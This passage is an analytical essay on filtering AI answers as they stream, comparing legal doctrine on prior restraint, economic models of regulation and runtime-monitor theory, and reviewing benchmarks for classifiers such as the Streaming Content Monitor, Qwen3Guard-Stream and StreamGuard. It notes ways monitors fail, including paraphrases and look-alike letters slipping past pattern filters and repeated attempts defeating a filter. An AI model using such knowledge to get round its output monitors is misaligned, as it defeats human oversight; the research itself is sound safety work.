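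Chief Justice Burger's objection that a judge can only speculate about the effects of unpublished speech applies well to input screening, where even the text of the answer has to be guessed. It is much weaker against a filter that holds back the whole answer for review, because the classifier has the full text. How the user would act on the answer is still uncertain, but that matters less for a synthesis route, which is dangerous in itself, than for a persuasive essay, whose harm depends on its readers.

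AI filtering is more secretive than licensing was. A banned film had a title, and the exhibitor could tell people what they were missing. When a company blocks a prompt, no answer exists to describe, and when it suppresses a finished answer, the only copy may be in the company's records. If the company acts only after delivering an answer, users at least know what they read. But companies also suspend accounts in private, without the open trial that Emerson thought would expose abuses, so private punishment keeps only part of the advantage he saw in public punishment.

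The collateral bar rule does not apply to automated filters, because no court has issued an order. But a company whose terms forbid users to get around its safeguards can suspend someone for evading the filter, even if the answer was harmless. This resembles the older licensing offence, for which the church court summoned Berthelet over a sermon that nobody objected to.

That leaves Bickel's contrast between punishment that chills and restraint that freezes. Nobody can fine a model or send it to prison, so a penalty can only change the behaviour of people. The bookseller's calculation applies to users with small changes. Suppose an innocent question is worth $b$ to the user, the account is worth $S$, and the company will wrongly suspend the account over that question with probability $p$. Even a user who is indifferent to risk will keep quiet when

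$$b < pS$$

As a hypothetical example, if asking a question carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing an account worth $2,000, the expected loss is $2, which is enough to deter a user from asking a question worth $1. Someone who opened a free account that morning has almost nothing to lose and will ask anything. The threat of suspension therefore deters people with valuable accounts, who are mostly harmless, and does little to deter the person the company most wants to stop. Mayton's argument against punishment is stronger here than in the courts he wrote about, because his bookseller could at least hope for an acquittal at trial.

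A user loses one answer to a wrongful block but the whole account to a wrongful suspension. For ordinary questions, the traditional ranking therefore seems to me backwards, and a sensible user would prefer the filter. This holds only if the company does not count blocked prompts towards a suspension. If it does, the user faces both the restraint and the threat of later punishment, as New York booksellers did when the state added an injunction to its criminal law.

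A legislature could punish the company instead. The company would then filter more heavily to avoid the penalty, so a law written as subsequent punishment would act as a prior restraint on users. This is collateral censorship again, and it makes the legal distinction a poor guide to how any particular AI law will affect users.

The exception for grave and irreparable harm applies almost unchanged to AI filters, because no later penalty can repair the damage from disclosing a troopship's sailing date or a working recipe for a nerve agent. The limit that the hydrogen-bomb case exposed also applies. If the user can find the same text elsewhere, blocking it delays the harm at most.

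### The European ruling on upload filters

In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on automated screening before publication. Article 17 of the 2019 European Union copyright directive makes platforms that host users' uploads liable for infringing material unless they meet certain conditions. Poland asked the court to annul the article as a violation of freedom of expression.

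The court agreed with much of Poland's description. As Computer Law Review International's *Court of Justice of the EU* summarises the ruling, platforms that want to avoid liability must in effect review uploads beforehand once rightholders have supplied the necessary information, and depending on the number and type of files they have to use automatic tools. The judges saw no current alternative to such tools and accepted that the liability regime restricts expression, according to IPKat (2022), a blog on intellectual property law. They upheld it because the directive surrounds the filtering with safeguards:

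- A filter has to distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful uploads. One that cannot, and so blocks lawful ones, is incompatible with freedom of expression.
- Users keep the right to upload lawful uses of other people's work, such as quotation, criticism and parody, and platforms must tell them so.
- A platform has to act only on works for which rightholders have supplied the relevant information.
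- Nobody may impose a general duty to monitor, or require a platform to block material whose illegality it could establish only by making its own independent assessment.
- Users can complain about a block. The platform must deal with the complaint without undue delay and have a human review it, and users can also turn to an out-of-court procedure or a judge.

*Freedman* required a judge's decision before any final ban. The European court allowed software to block first and relied on narrow targets and quick correction to limit the damage. The European model is more practical for filters that make a huge number of small decisions, because no court could review even a tiny fraction of them.

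Guard classifiers would still have trouble with the rule about independent assessment. Unlike copyright filters, which can compare uploads with reference files from rightholders, they have no copy of the forbidden answer and must judge text that may never have existed before. The ruling concerns legally required filtering of public uploads, so it does not govern a filter that a company voluntarily applies to private chats. But it suggests that a European law requiring AI companies to block "harmful" answers would be harder to defend than one that listed particular chemical agents and production steps. Quintais (2022), in *Between Filters and Fundamental Rights*, also saw potential implications for platform regulation and content moderation generally.

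Human review would be too slow to help a student in the middle of a conversation, who will have given up long before anyone replies. It could help a university laboratory if the filter keeps wrongly blocking the same kind of request.

### Acting before harm or after it

Economists have asked a similar question about dangerous activities, without treating publication as special. Donald Wittman's *Prior Regulation Versus Post Liability* (1977) framed the question as a choice between monitoring inputs, such as a driver's speed, and monitoring outputs, such as a crash. In AI, the prompt is called the input and the answer the output, but in Wittman's terms both would be inputs, and the output would be a harm such as a poisoning. Issacharoff's *Regulating after the Fact* (2007) cites Wittman as part of a literature that contrasts the certainty of rules made in advance with the flexibility of liability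 imposed later.

Issacharoff thinks the United States mostly regulates consequences and leaves entry to markets open, with drugs as a notable exception. The Food and Drug Administration licenses medicines before sale on the premise that the threat of a ruined reputation is not enough when a product could do vast harm. Merger law uses a gentler form of advance review, in which certain companies must notify the government and wait, but may go ahead if it does not respond in time. Hold-and-release likewise needs a rule for what happens to the text when the classifier is slow or has crashed. Releasing it by default follows the merger model rather than the drug model.

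The economist Steven Shavell gave the most useful account of when to act early. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which a journal published in 1984, names four determinants:

1. whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk;
2. whether the party could pay for the full harm;
3. whether the party might escape a lawsuit;
4. what each method costs to administer.

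Superior private knowledge favours waiting. Inability to pay and a good chance of escape favour acting early, and administrative cost can favour either.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts the first three into a formula. A party spends $x$ on care, which lowers the probability $p(x)$ of an accident that would do harm $h$. The best level of care for society minimises $x + p(x)h$. A party with assets $y$, who faces a lawsuit with probability $q$ after an accident, minimises something smaller:

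$$x + p(x)\,q\min\{h, y\}$$

A party takes too little care whenever $q$ is below 1 or $y$ is below $h$. A regulator avoids this problem by imposing a standard $s$ on everyone. But the regulator knows only the average harm $E(h)$ and so minimises $s + p(s)E(h)$, which makes the standard too strict for safe parties and too lax for dangerous ones.

Regulation works better than liability when $q$ or $y$ is low enough, or when the parties are very similar. Using both is often better still, because liability leads the more dangerous parties to take extra care, which lets the regulator relax the standard for everyone. If $q$ or $y$ is very low, however, liability adds nothing and the regulator can't relax the standard.

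A filter with one threshold for all users has the same weakness as the uniform standard because it is too strict for the student and too lax for a poisoner. If account sanctions take the place of liability, Shavell's model suggests that a company can use a more lenient filter for users who have good reason to fear a sanction, but gains nothing in safety by relaxing it for anyone else. This is an analogy, since Shavell was modelling careless accidents and a poisoner acts deliberately. The model also assumes an authority that wants the best result for society, whereas an AI company considers mainly its own costs.

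Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, says that methods of enforcement differ in the type of sanction, in who takes action and in the stage at which they act. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, divides the stages into before the act, after the act but independently of any harm, and after the harm. The legal contrast between restraint and punishment leaves out the middle stage, which is important for filters. A slur does its harm when the user reads it, but a weapon recipe does none until someone uses it, so a company that suspends the account or calls the police after delivering the recipe may still be acting before the harm.

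Penalties at the middle stage can also be smaller than penalties for harm. In Shavell's example, an act brings someone a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. A penalty imposed only if harm occurs deters only people with assets of at least 500, because a 10% chance of losing 500 offsets the benefit of 50. A penalty of 100 that is certain to follow the act deters anyone with assets of at least 50.

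For an anonymous user, the determinants conflict. The user knows why they are asking and the company doesn't, which favours waiting. But the account may be worth nothing, the user can open another under a new name, and a victim would struggle to trace the harm to a conversation. Administrative cost now also favours acting early, which it didn't when Shavell wrote. He compared cheap prevention, such as a fence round a reservoir, with prevention that would be absurdly expensive, such as a police officer in every car to prevent bad turns. A guard classifier does much the same job as that officer, at a price companies can afford. For seriously harmful requests, three of the four determinants therefore favour acting early. The case is weaker for mildly harmful requests, because blocked harmless answers count as lost benefits in Shavell's measure of welfare, even when screening is free.

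A paying company that builds its own product on the model is in nearly the opposite position. It knows its business better than the model's developer does, it has assets and a contract to lose, and the developer can identify it if something goes wrong. An occasional dispute may also do less harm than constant false alarms in a toxicology firm's software. All of this favours a lenient filter backed by sanctions. But the company's own customers may be as anonymous as any other users, so the argument is much stronger for a firm whose staff use the model than for one that offers it to the public.

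*In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* challenges a consensus in favour of acting after the fact. It reports that, in mathematical simulations, even modest advance information can sharply reduce the losses from treating different parties alike. For an AI company, that information might be proof that a customer runs a licensed laboratory. The company could then set different thresholds for different customers instead of one for the student, the laboratory and the poisoner.

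With a mass-casualty weapon, the attacker's inability to pay for the harm almost settles the case for acting early. Suppose an attack would do $10 billion of damage, and the attacker has $100,000 and an even chance of escaping. The expected payment is $50,000, or 0.0005% of the harm. Prison adds some deterrence, but not for an attacker who expects to die. The attacker's knowledge of his own purpose no longer favours waiting, because a penalty that cannot deter him gives him no reason to use that knowledge to avoid harm. The developer may also know more than most users about which technical steps are dangerous, and Shavell's analysis favours early action when the authority has better information.

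Administrative cost is the awkward determinant, because the company has to screen a huge number of innocent exchanges to find a few dangerous ones. Shavell observes that safety regulators faced with a similar problem mostly limit themselves to things they can judge with fair confidence. They require a hotel to install sprinklers but do not normally regulate how much wood it keeps in the basement. A filter that followed the same principle would block the production steps for a nerve agent but allow questions about general toxicology.

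## What theory says about judging an unfinished answer

A filter can seldom be certain that an answer is harmful, so its operator has to decide how much suspicion justifies a block. Decision theory has a simple rule for this. Let $p$ be the probability that the answer is harmful, $B$ the cost of blocking a harmless answer, and $H$ the harm done by letting a harmful one through. Blocking costs $(1-p)B$ on average and letting the answer through costs $pH$, so the operator should block when

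$$p > \frac{B}{B+H}$$

If a wrongful block does 1 unit of damage and a miss does 20, the operator should block once the probability that the answer is harmful passes about 4.8%. If a miss does 10,000 units of damage, as it might when the answer supplies a step towards a nerve agent, the threshold drops to about 0.01%. Among borderline cases, the operator would then be right to block about 10,000 harmless answers for each harmful one.

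Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, makes the same point about credit cards. A bank can be right to refuse a large purchase that is most likely legitimate. In his example, refusing a fraudster gains the bank $20, refusing an honest customer loses it $20, approving an honest purchase earns 2% of the price, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole price. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 purchase when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $1,000 purchase when it exceeds about 4%. It would be a mistake for the bank to use one threshold for every purchase, or for a safety filter to use the same threshold for slurs and nerve agents.

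Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. For a filter, the natural baseline is what would happen without it, so $H$ should include only the harm that a block would prevent. That harm is small if the recipe is easy to find elsewhere.

The rule also needs a true probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, but only one real exchange in 1,000 is harmful. If harmful and harmless texts each otherwise look the same as they did in training, Elkan's correction turns a score of 0.99 into a probability of about 9%, and a score of 0.95 into about 2%. With $H$ at 20, the operator should block at 0.99 but not at 0.95.

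Very low thresholds are hard to apply. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) found that scores from a general language model without further training took only 10 or 11 different values. Such a coarse scale is unlikely to separate a risk of 0.01% from a risk of 1%.

Guaranteeing a very low error rate also takes many examples. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, a study of filters for AI agents, Ray (2026) tried to guarantee that each of 23 judge models would miss at most 5% of violations. For every model, the only threshold that qualified blocked everything. The sample was too small for any other result, because only half of its 35 violations were available for setting the threshold, and a 5% guarantee of this kind needs at least 19. A 0.01% guarantee would need 9,999, and few developers can have that many real examples of a violation such as a request for nerve agents.

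### What waiting adds and what it costs

Each further token gives the classifier more information. Ray proves that, for a single decision, an ideal judge with more information can always do at least as well on false blocks and misses together as one with less. It does better only if the extra text bears on the question, and another paragraph about nerve enzymes may not. Real classifiers aren't ideal, and a long answer can confuse them. Input screening has the least information. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved under cryptographic assumptions that for some language models no efficient prompt filter can reliably tell harmful prompts from innocent ones.

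Ray's result compares judges at the moment of decision and leaves out what happens while they wait. In plain streaming, the user is reading. Suppose the chemistry student's answer has reached "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", the probability of a real procedure is $p$, and the next sentence will settle the matter. Stopping now costs $(1-p)B$ on average. Waiting costs nothing if the answer is harmless, but if it is a procedure the student receives a share $s$ of the harm before the filter acts. The operator should wait only if

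$$psH < (1-p)B$$

In an invented example, $p$ is 10%, $s$ is one-fifth and $B$ is 1. With $H$ at 20, the expected loss is 0.4 from waiting and 0.9 from stopping, so the filter should let one more sentence through, although 10% is about twice the blocking threshold. With $H$ at 10,000, the expected loss from waiting is 200, and the filter should stop at once. If the service holds the sentence back until it has checked it, $s$ is zero and waiting only delays the answer, so the operator can wait at either level of harm.

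$H$ also falls as harmful text reaches the user. If half the harm is done, $H$ drops from 20 to 10 and the threshold rises to about 9%, assuming a wrongful block is as bad as before. When the answer is a step-by-step procedure, though, $H$ may stay high until the last step arrives.

For a streamed answer, $p$ should therefore describe the text still to come. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers make this kind of prediction, and so does the filter in *Predict, Don't React* (2026), which scores an unfinished answer by how harmful its likely continuations are.

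How long a filter should wait also depends on how much the operator values speed relative to accuracy. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), a paper on spotting failing conversations early, proves that as accuracy matters more, an ideal monitor raises the alarm immediately in fewer situations. Besides delaying the decision, waiting can make a real filter miss more harmful answers. Li and colleagues found this when they made their filter wait for more flagged tokens, though it also stopped fewer harmless answers.

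### What a filter that can only stop is able to enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers a similar problem in computer science, in which a monitor watches a program step by step and can only halt it. One of his examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. To enforce this rule, the monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file and, if it has, halt the program when it next tries to send a message.

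Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties. These are rules for which nothing that happens later can repair a violation. Write $P(\sigma)$ when a sequence of steps $\sigma$ obeys the rule. Then $P$ is a safety property if, for every $\sigma$,

$$\neg P(\sigma) \Rightarrow \exists\,\sigma' \preceq \sigma \;\; \forall\,\tau \succeq \sigma' : \neg P(\tau)$$

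In words, every sequence that breaks the rule has an opening $\sigma'$ that no continuation $\tau$ can rescue.

A ban on printing a particular slur is a safety property, but a rule that an answer quoting propaganda must also rebut it is not, because an unfinished answer may still go on to include the rebuttal. If a history teacher asks for a wartime leaflet and a reply to it, the model might quote the leaflet in full before answering it claim by claim. That answer would be unrebutted propaganda halfway through but a good lesson once complete.

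A filter that can only stop an answer has no good option here. If it lets the quotation through, the model may end the answer there and break the rule. If it stops the answer before the quotation, it cuts off a lesson that would have been acceptable. Stopping just after the quotation is worst, because the teacher gets the leaflet without a reply, which is what the rule was meant to prevent.

The operator can avoid this problem by adopting a stricter rule. A ban on quoting propaganda at all is a safety property, and any answer that obeys it also obeys the original rule. But the ban blocks every lesson of this kind, and Schneider points out that, taken to its limit, this approach leads to a rule that forbids everything.

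Schneider observes that "nobody waits forever for a resource" is not a safety property, but "nobody waits longer than a set time" is. By the same reasoning, a filter that can only stop an answer can enforce a limit of 200 words of propaganda without a rebuttal. This rule has a built-in exposure window, because a user may read 200 words of propaganda before the filter stops the answer.

A monitor that sees only one answer at a time cannot enforce certain rules, even if it can hold text back. For example, nobody can tell from a single answer whether the model has broken the rule "Treat candidates from both parties alike."

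### Holding text back and releasing it

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes a more powerful monitor, called an edit automaton, which can halt a program, suppress one of its actions, or insert an action into the sequence. Its observable output must always obey the rule (soundness), and it must preserve the meaning of any sequence that already obeys the rule (transparency).

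The rules the automaton can enforce depend on whether it may delay actions. If it has to pass on each acceptable action before considering the next, and the program could take any actions in any order, its extra powers don't help and it can still enforce only safety properties. If it may delay, it can enforce any rule about finite sequences of actions, as long as a computer can decide whether a sequence obeys the rule. It holds actions back until the sequence so far is acceptable, then releases them together.

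Ligatti and colleagues illustrate this with a market where customers must pay for the apples they take. The automaton suppresses the taking until the payment arrives and then lets both happen, so an outside observer never sees an apple taken without payment. A filter could treat the history lesson the same way, showing the introduction but holding the leaflet until the rebuttal was complete. If the model never wrote a rebuttal, the teacher would get only the introduction.

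This is a strong theoretical argument for hold-and-release, but the proof depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that a late answer is equivalent to an immediate one. Ligatti and colleagues recognise that delay can matter in interactive programs, and the teacher would notice a stalled screen. The second is that the monitor can tell for certain whether the text obeys the rule. A classifier can still misjudge an answer, even if holding text back lets it see how the answer continues.

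The technique also fails for actions that must take effect before the program can continue. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), the same three researchers give the example of email, where a monitor cannot pretend to send a message and wait for the reply before deciding whether to send it. An ordinary answer avoids this problem because the model doesn't need the reader's reaction to write the next sentence. An AI agent that makes payments often needs a response before it can continue. Ray proves that a gate which must allow or block each irreversible action as it comes can enforce only safety properties, the same limit that applies to Schneider's monitor.

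### Checking before the completing chunk

Even a filter that only looks for fixed patterns has to check each chunk before releasing it. Otherwise, the user receives the chunk that completes a forbidden pattern before the filter finds the match. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, analyses a filter of this kind that his company uses in its product. Each rule has two patterns, and the filter blocks the answer once both patterns from a rule have appeared anywhere in it.

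The complication is that a match can be provisional. Frost demonstrates this with a harmless rule against answers that contain both the whole word "color" and the whole word "shape":

| New chunk | Text so far | Whole word "color"? | Whole word "shape"? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | color | Yes, for now | No | Release |
| "s" and a space | colors | No | No | Release |
| "color" and a space | colors color | Yes, permanently | No | Release |
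| "shape" | colors color shape | Yes, permanently | Yes, for now | Withhold "shape" |

"Color" counts as a whole word only because the text ends there, and the next chunk turns it into "colors". A filter that recorded the match permanently would later block "colors shape", which the rule allows. The match on "shape" is also provisional, since an "s" might follow, but the filter has to decide before it releases the chunk, so it blocks.

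Frost proved that a filter can do this without rereading the answer. The filter keeps a record of how far each pattern has progressed, and before every release it reaches the same decision as a filter that rereads the whole text, however the service divides the answer into chunks. The two methods agreed in all of the roughly 202,000 test cases. For 16,384 characters in 64-character chunks, keeping a record took about 30 milliseconds and rereading took 97, but rereading was faster with 512-character chunks.

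The outcome can still depend on where the service cuts the text. Both filters would have released "shapes" if it had arrived in one piece, but cutting it after the "e" ends the answer.

The more serious limit is that Frost proves conformity to a fixed list of patterns, not safety. Paraphrases get through, as do words spelled with look-alike letters from another alphabet. He therefore presents the filter as a backstop and makes no claim about how much harmful text it catches.

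### How false alarms add up

A filter that checks an answer repeatedly gets repeated chances to be wrong, and under streaming interruption a single false alarm ends the answer. If each of $n$ independent checks has a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the probability that a harmless answer sets off at least one of them is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^n$$

If a filter checks an answer sixteen times, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time, it will wrongly interrupt about 1.6% of sound answers. Checking every token requires a much lower false-alarm rate per check. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, studied detectors meant to detect when a model starts making things up, using answers of about 120 tokens. To interrupt only 1% of sound answers, such a detector needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% per token.

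Assuming that the checks are independent is pessimistic, because successive checks cover nearly the same text and tend to make the same mistakes. In Itkin's data, one detector's scores for neighbouring tokens had a correlation of 0.94. If all sixteen checks always erred together, the error rate for the whole answer would stay at 0.1%, so a real filter's rate should fall between 0.1% and 1.6%.

An operator can avoid guessing by measuring errors per answer instead of per check. *StopLoss* (2026) describes a monitor that aborts an AI agent's work when it seems likely to fail. The developers took runs that had succeeded, recorded the highest score each reached at any checkpoint, and set the threshold so that no more than a chosen share of those runs would have crossed it. The same method would work with harmless answers. The resulting threshold is usually higher than a single check would need,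 so a service that adds checks without improving its classifier will miss more harmful answers or stop them later.

Misses also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a filter misses 1% of harmful requests and a user makes 100 independent attempts, the probability that at least one gets through is about 63%. Ray shows that two systems with identical error rates can therefore perform differently, depending on whether a block ends the attempts or leads to another. Tests on isolated prompts cannot show which will happen.

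### Delay against error

In the 1940s, statisticians worked out how to control the errors of repeated checking. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding between 2 Courses of Action*, described a plan in which the investigator decides how much risk of each mistake to accept, then collects cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose. In the standard version, the sequential probability ratio test, the investigator calculates after each observation how many times likelier the evidence so far is under one hypothesis than under the other.

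Suppose a filter's operator accepts a probability $\alpha$ of stopping a harmless answer and $\beta$ of passing a harmful one. The filter would stop the answer when the likelihood ratio in favour of harm reached about $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, and clear it when the ratio fell to about $\beta/(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha$ at 1% and $\beta$ at 5%, it would stop at 95 to 1. Cutting $\alpha$ to 0.1% would raise that threshold to 950 to 1, and the filter would have to read more text to reach it. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than this one, so an operator who wants fewer errors from the same evidence has to accept more delay.

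Wald's test suits an answer that is harmful or harmless from its first word. The student's answer might turn harmful only in the third paragraph, and a long innocent introduction would then count as evidence against a later alarm. Change detection, which Itkin applies to streamed text, deals with this by keeping a running total of the evidence and resetting it to zero whenever it would go negative. The detector raises the alarm when the total passes a limit. When false alarms are rare, the average delay cannot be much less than

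$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{D}$$

tokens, where $\gamma$ is the average number of sound tokens between false alarms and $D$ is the average amount of evidence in each token after the change.

Because of the logarithm, reducing false alarms need not add much delay. Itkin puts the minimum delay at about 1.3 tokens when there is one false alarm per 100 tokens. Reducing the rate to one per 12,000 tokens, or a false alarm in roughly 1% of 120-token answers, only doubles that minimum.

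Real detectors fell far short of that. Itkin's fastest detector caught fewer than a third of the fabrications and took 11 to 13 tokens to react to those it caught. Counting each miss as a delay until the end of the answer raises the average delay to 56 to 66 tokens. The allowed false-alarm rate, one per 100 tokens, was also very high for a filter that ends answers. If the alarms were independent, that rate would interrupt about 70% of sound 120-token answers.

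A false statement may be harder to spot than a weapon recipe, so a guard classifier could do better than this. Itkin traced most of the gap to the detector's score, which used less than a quarter of the evidence estimated to be in each token. Rescaling the score did not help, and adding input features made no measurable difference.

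## Benchmark experiments on stopping answers midway

Researchers usually test filters for streamed answers on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of prompts and answers with the harmful ones labeled. They replay each stored answer to the classifier a piece at a time and record whether and where it would have stopped the answer. This is a fair test of detection, because a classifier that only monitors the answer doesn't change what the model writes before the stop. But a replay leaves out network delays, busy servers and users who rephrase a blocked question and try again.

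The usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful answers that the classifier flags).

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is low if either rate is low. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for harmful answers and the F1 for harmless ones. The scores below run from 0 to 100.

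### Why a classifier trained on complete answers fails on partial ones

The easiest way to build a streaming filter is to take a classifier trained on complete answers and rerun it as the text grows. To measure how much this reduces performance, Li and colleagues trained several classifiers on complete answers and tested each on both complete and partial ones. The largest, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored a macro F1 of 92.75 on complete answers and only 78.60 on partial ones.

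False positives account for the whole fall. On partial answers the classifier caught 98% of the harmful ones, up from 92%, but it wrongly flagged about 37% of the harmless ones, up from 7%. This happened even though it stopped an answer only at the tenth token that scored at least 0.9. Both settings were the highest the researchers tried, so higher ones might have done better. This was the worst result of the four classifiers they tested, and the best lost only about 3 points.

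The problem arises partly because repeated checks give a classifier more chances to be wrong, and partly because the classifier treats every fragment as a finished answer. Suppose someone asks how burglars open locks, and the model describes three methods before recommending better locks. If the answer ended after the three methods, it would look like a burglar's manual, and a classifier trained only on complete answers hasn't been trained to allow for the advice that follows.

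Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, found a similar gap in a probe that reads the main model's internal state. On answers to prompts from WildGuard, a widely used safety dataset, one version scored 84 when only its verdict at the last token counted, but 51 when any token could stop the answer. The researchers then changed only the training. They taught the probe to treat the first ten tokens of every answer as harmless and to match the answer's label on the last ten, and they penalised scores that fluctuated or fell back after rising. The score on complete answers barely changed, at 85, but the score when any token could stop the answer rose to 83. The partial text had contained enough evidence, but the original training had not taught the probe to use it.

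### FineHarm and the Streaming Content Monitor

Training a classifier on partial answers is easier with labels that show which parts of an answer are harmful. Li and colleagues therefore built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts and answers. They took answers from WildGuard and added harmful ones from a model modified not to refuse. They labelled the new answers by a majority vote of three moderation tools. A language model then labelled every sentence, and they dropped any answer whose sentence labels contradicted its overall label. Within each harmful sentence, they marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and the other words as harmless.

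This rule is crude, since it labels "password" as a harmful word in a sentence about stealing someone's password. The researchers chose it after trying two subtler methods, reading the results and finding them unreasonable. One method compared how likely each word was under a safe model and an unrestricted one, and the other asked a model to delete as few words as possible to make the answer harmless. The researchers acknowledge that their rule may miss harm that depends on context.

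Their classifier, the Streaming Content Monitor, learns from word labels and whole-answer labels together. During training, one part scores each token and another scores the complete answer. The training pushes up the value of

$$1 - c_{\text{hol}} + c_{\text{hol}}\,c_{\text{tok}}$$

where $c_{\text{hol}}$ is the estimated probability that the whole answer is harmful and $c_{\text{tok}}$ is the highest score of any token. The expression approaches zero only when the monitor judges the whole answer harmful but finds no harmful token in it. In this way the token scores absorb some of what the ending of an answer reveals. The researchers then discard the part that scores complete answers and use the token scorer alone. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter monitor without this expression, it missed 7.6% of harmful answers instead of 2.8%.

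The monitor stops an answer under a "delay-*k*" rule, once it has marked *k* tokens as harmful:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{i} \mathbb{1}[c_j \ge \theta] \ge k$$

Here $c_j$ is the score of token $j$, $\theta$ is the threshold for a single token, and $i$ is the latest token. The marked tokens need not be adjacent, so a long harmless answer can reach the limit if enough scattered tokens are wrongly marked.

With $\theta$ at 0.7 and *k* at 4, the largest monitor reached a macro F1 of 97.45 and wrongly flagged only 2.3% of harmless answers. The classifier of the same size, 7 billion parameters, scored 92.75 on complete answers. It was a weak baseline for judging the value of waiting for the full answer, because a smaller classifier scored 98.19 on complete answers.

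Raising *k* increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and cut recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. At the most lenient setting, about one stop in fifty was a mistake and about nine in a hundred harmful answers got through. About 44% of the answers in FineHarm are harmful, so precision would be much lower on a service where harmful answers are rare.

FineHarm also makes it fairly easy to guess from the topic whether an answer is harmful. A filter that flagged every answer to a harmful prompt would catch about 99% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 37% of harmless ones, presumably including many refusals or warnings. The 7-billion-parameter classifier had almost identical results on partial answers. This may be a coincidence, but it would make sense if the classifier was mostly recognising dangerous subjects, whereas the monitor clearly did more than that.

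On average, the monitor stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens, or about 75 words for one of average length in FineHarm. It caught about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%.

These figures measure timing from the start of the answer, but the harm may start much later. One prompt in the dataset asks the model to sort four numbers, write a poem about the ocean, explain how to break into someone's email, and suggest a healthy breakfast. Only the third part of the answer is harmful. A filter that cut the answer off during the poem would get credit for a correct and very early detection, although nothing harmful had appeared yet. The user would also lose the breakfast suggestion. A better measure would count from the first harmful sentence.

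### Detecting harm or forecasting it

Qwen3Guard-Stream is a streaming classifier that looks for the point where an answer has become harmful, whereas other streaming classifiers may estimate where the answer is heading. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team, presents it alongside a second kind of guard classifier that judges complete text. Both sort content into safe, controversial and unsafe. "Controversial" covers cases on which reasonable policies differ, and an operator can treat them as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The team found these cases by training strict and lenient classifiers and collecting the examples that the two labeled differently.

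To train the streaming version, the developers had to find the token at which each harmful answer became unsafe. They cut the answer off after each token and had several language models continue it. A token was a candidate if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial. That test alone would place the boundary too early, because models may produce harmful continuations whatever the last token was. So another model, given only the text so far and told not to guess what came next, also had to classify that text as unsafe. The developers used the first token that passed both tests as the boundary.

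The classifier flags an answer only when it rates two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial, so a single odd score doesn't end the answer. On average, it scored about two points lower than the version that reads complete answers.

StreamGuard, the classifier in *Predict, Don't React*, forecasts instead. Its target is the expected harm of the finished answer, given the prompt $x$ and the text so far $y_{\le t}$:

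$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{y}}\big[\,O(x,\; y_{\le t} + \tilde{y})\,\big]$$

Here $\tilde{y}$ is a possible continuation and $O$ is a judge's score from 0 to 1 for the completed answer. Averaging over every possible continuation is infeasible, so the researchers sampled 16, four from each of four models, and averaged their scores. They did this only to produce training examples. The finished classifier predicts the average directly, without generating any continuations.

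Suppose the chemistry student's answer has reached "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", and 4 of the 16 continuations are real procedures that score 1 while the other 12 score 0. The target is then 0.25. A boundary detector should still treat the text as safe, since it contains no instructions yet.

Both systems were tested on a benchmark built by the Qwen developers, for which people read 813 harmful answers and marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in each. *Predict, Don't React* counts a stop as on time if it comes by the end of that sentence. It also measures false positives on the harmless answers in XSTest, a test set that includes exchanges that only sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a computer process. The table gives results as percentages and model sizes in billions of parameters. Qwen3Guard-Stream ran in strict mode.

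| Classifier | On time | Late | Missed | False positives on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 0.6 | 88.3 | 2.1 | 9.6 | 7.1 |
| StreamGuard, 1 | 92.9 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4 | 91.0 | 2.7 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| StreamGuard, 3 | 92.4 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 | 89.9 | 2.2 | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| StreamGuard, 8 | 92.6 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 4.5 |

StreamGuard, the forecaster, missed fewer harmful answers than Qwen3Guard at every size. The difference between the two largest models is 3 points, or about 24 of the 813 answers. Some of that difference could come from the underlying models, since these versions of StreamGuard build on Meta's Llama and Qwen3Guard builds on Qwen.

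This benchmark is a weak test of timing. In 91% of the 813 answers, people marked the first sentence, so few answers have a harmless opening in which a filter could stop too soon. Every answer is harmful, and a stop before the marked sentence also counts as on time. A filter that stopped everything at the first word would therefore score 100%, and its fault would show only in the XSTest column. The Qwen developers use a stricter measure, which requires the first flag to fall inside the marked sentence, and their classifier did this in about 86% of cases. They also left out answers on which the human readers disagreed, which probably removed many of the hard ones.

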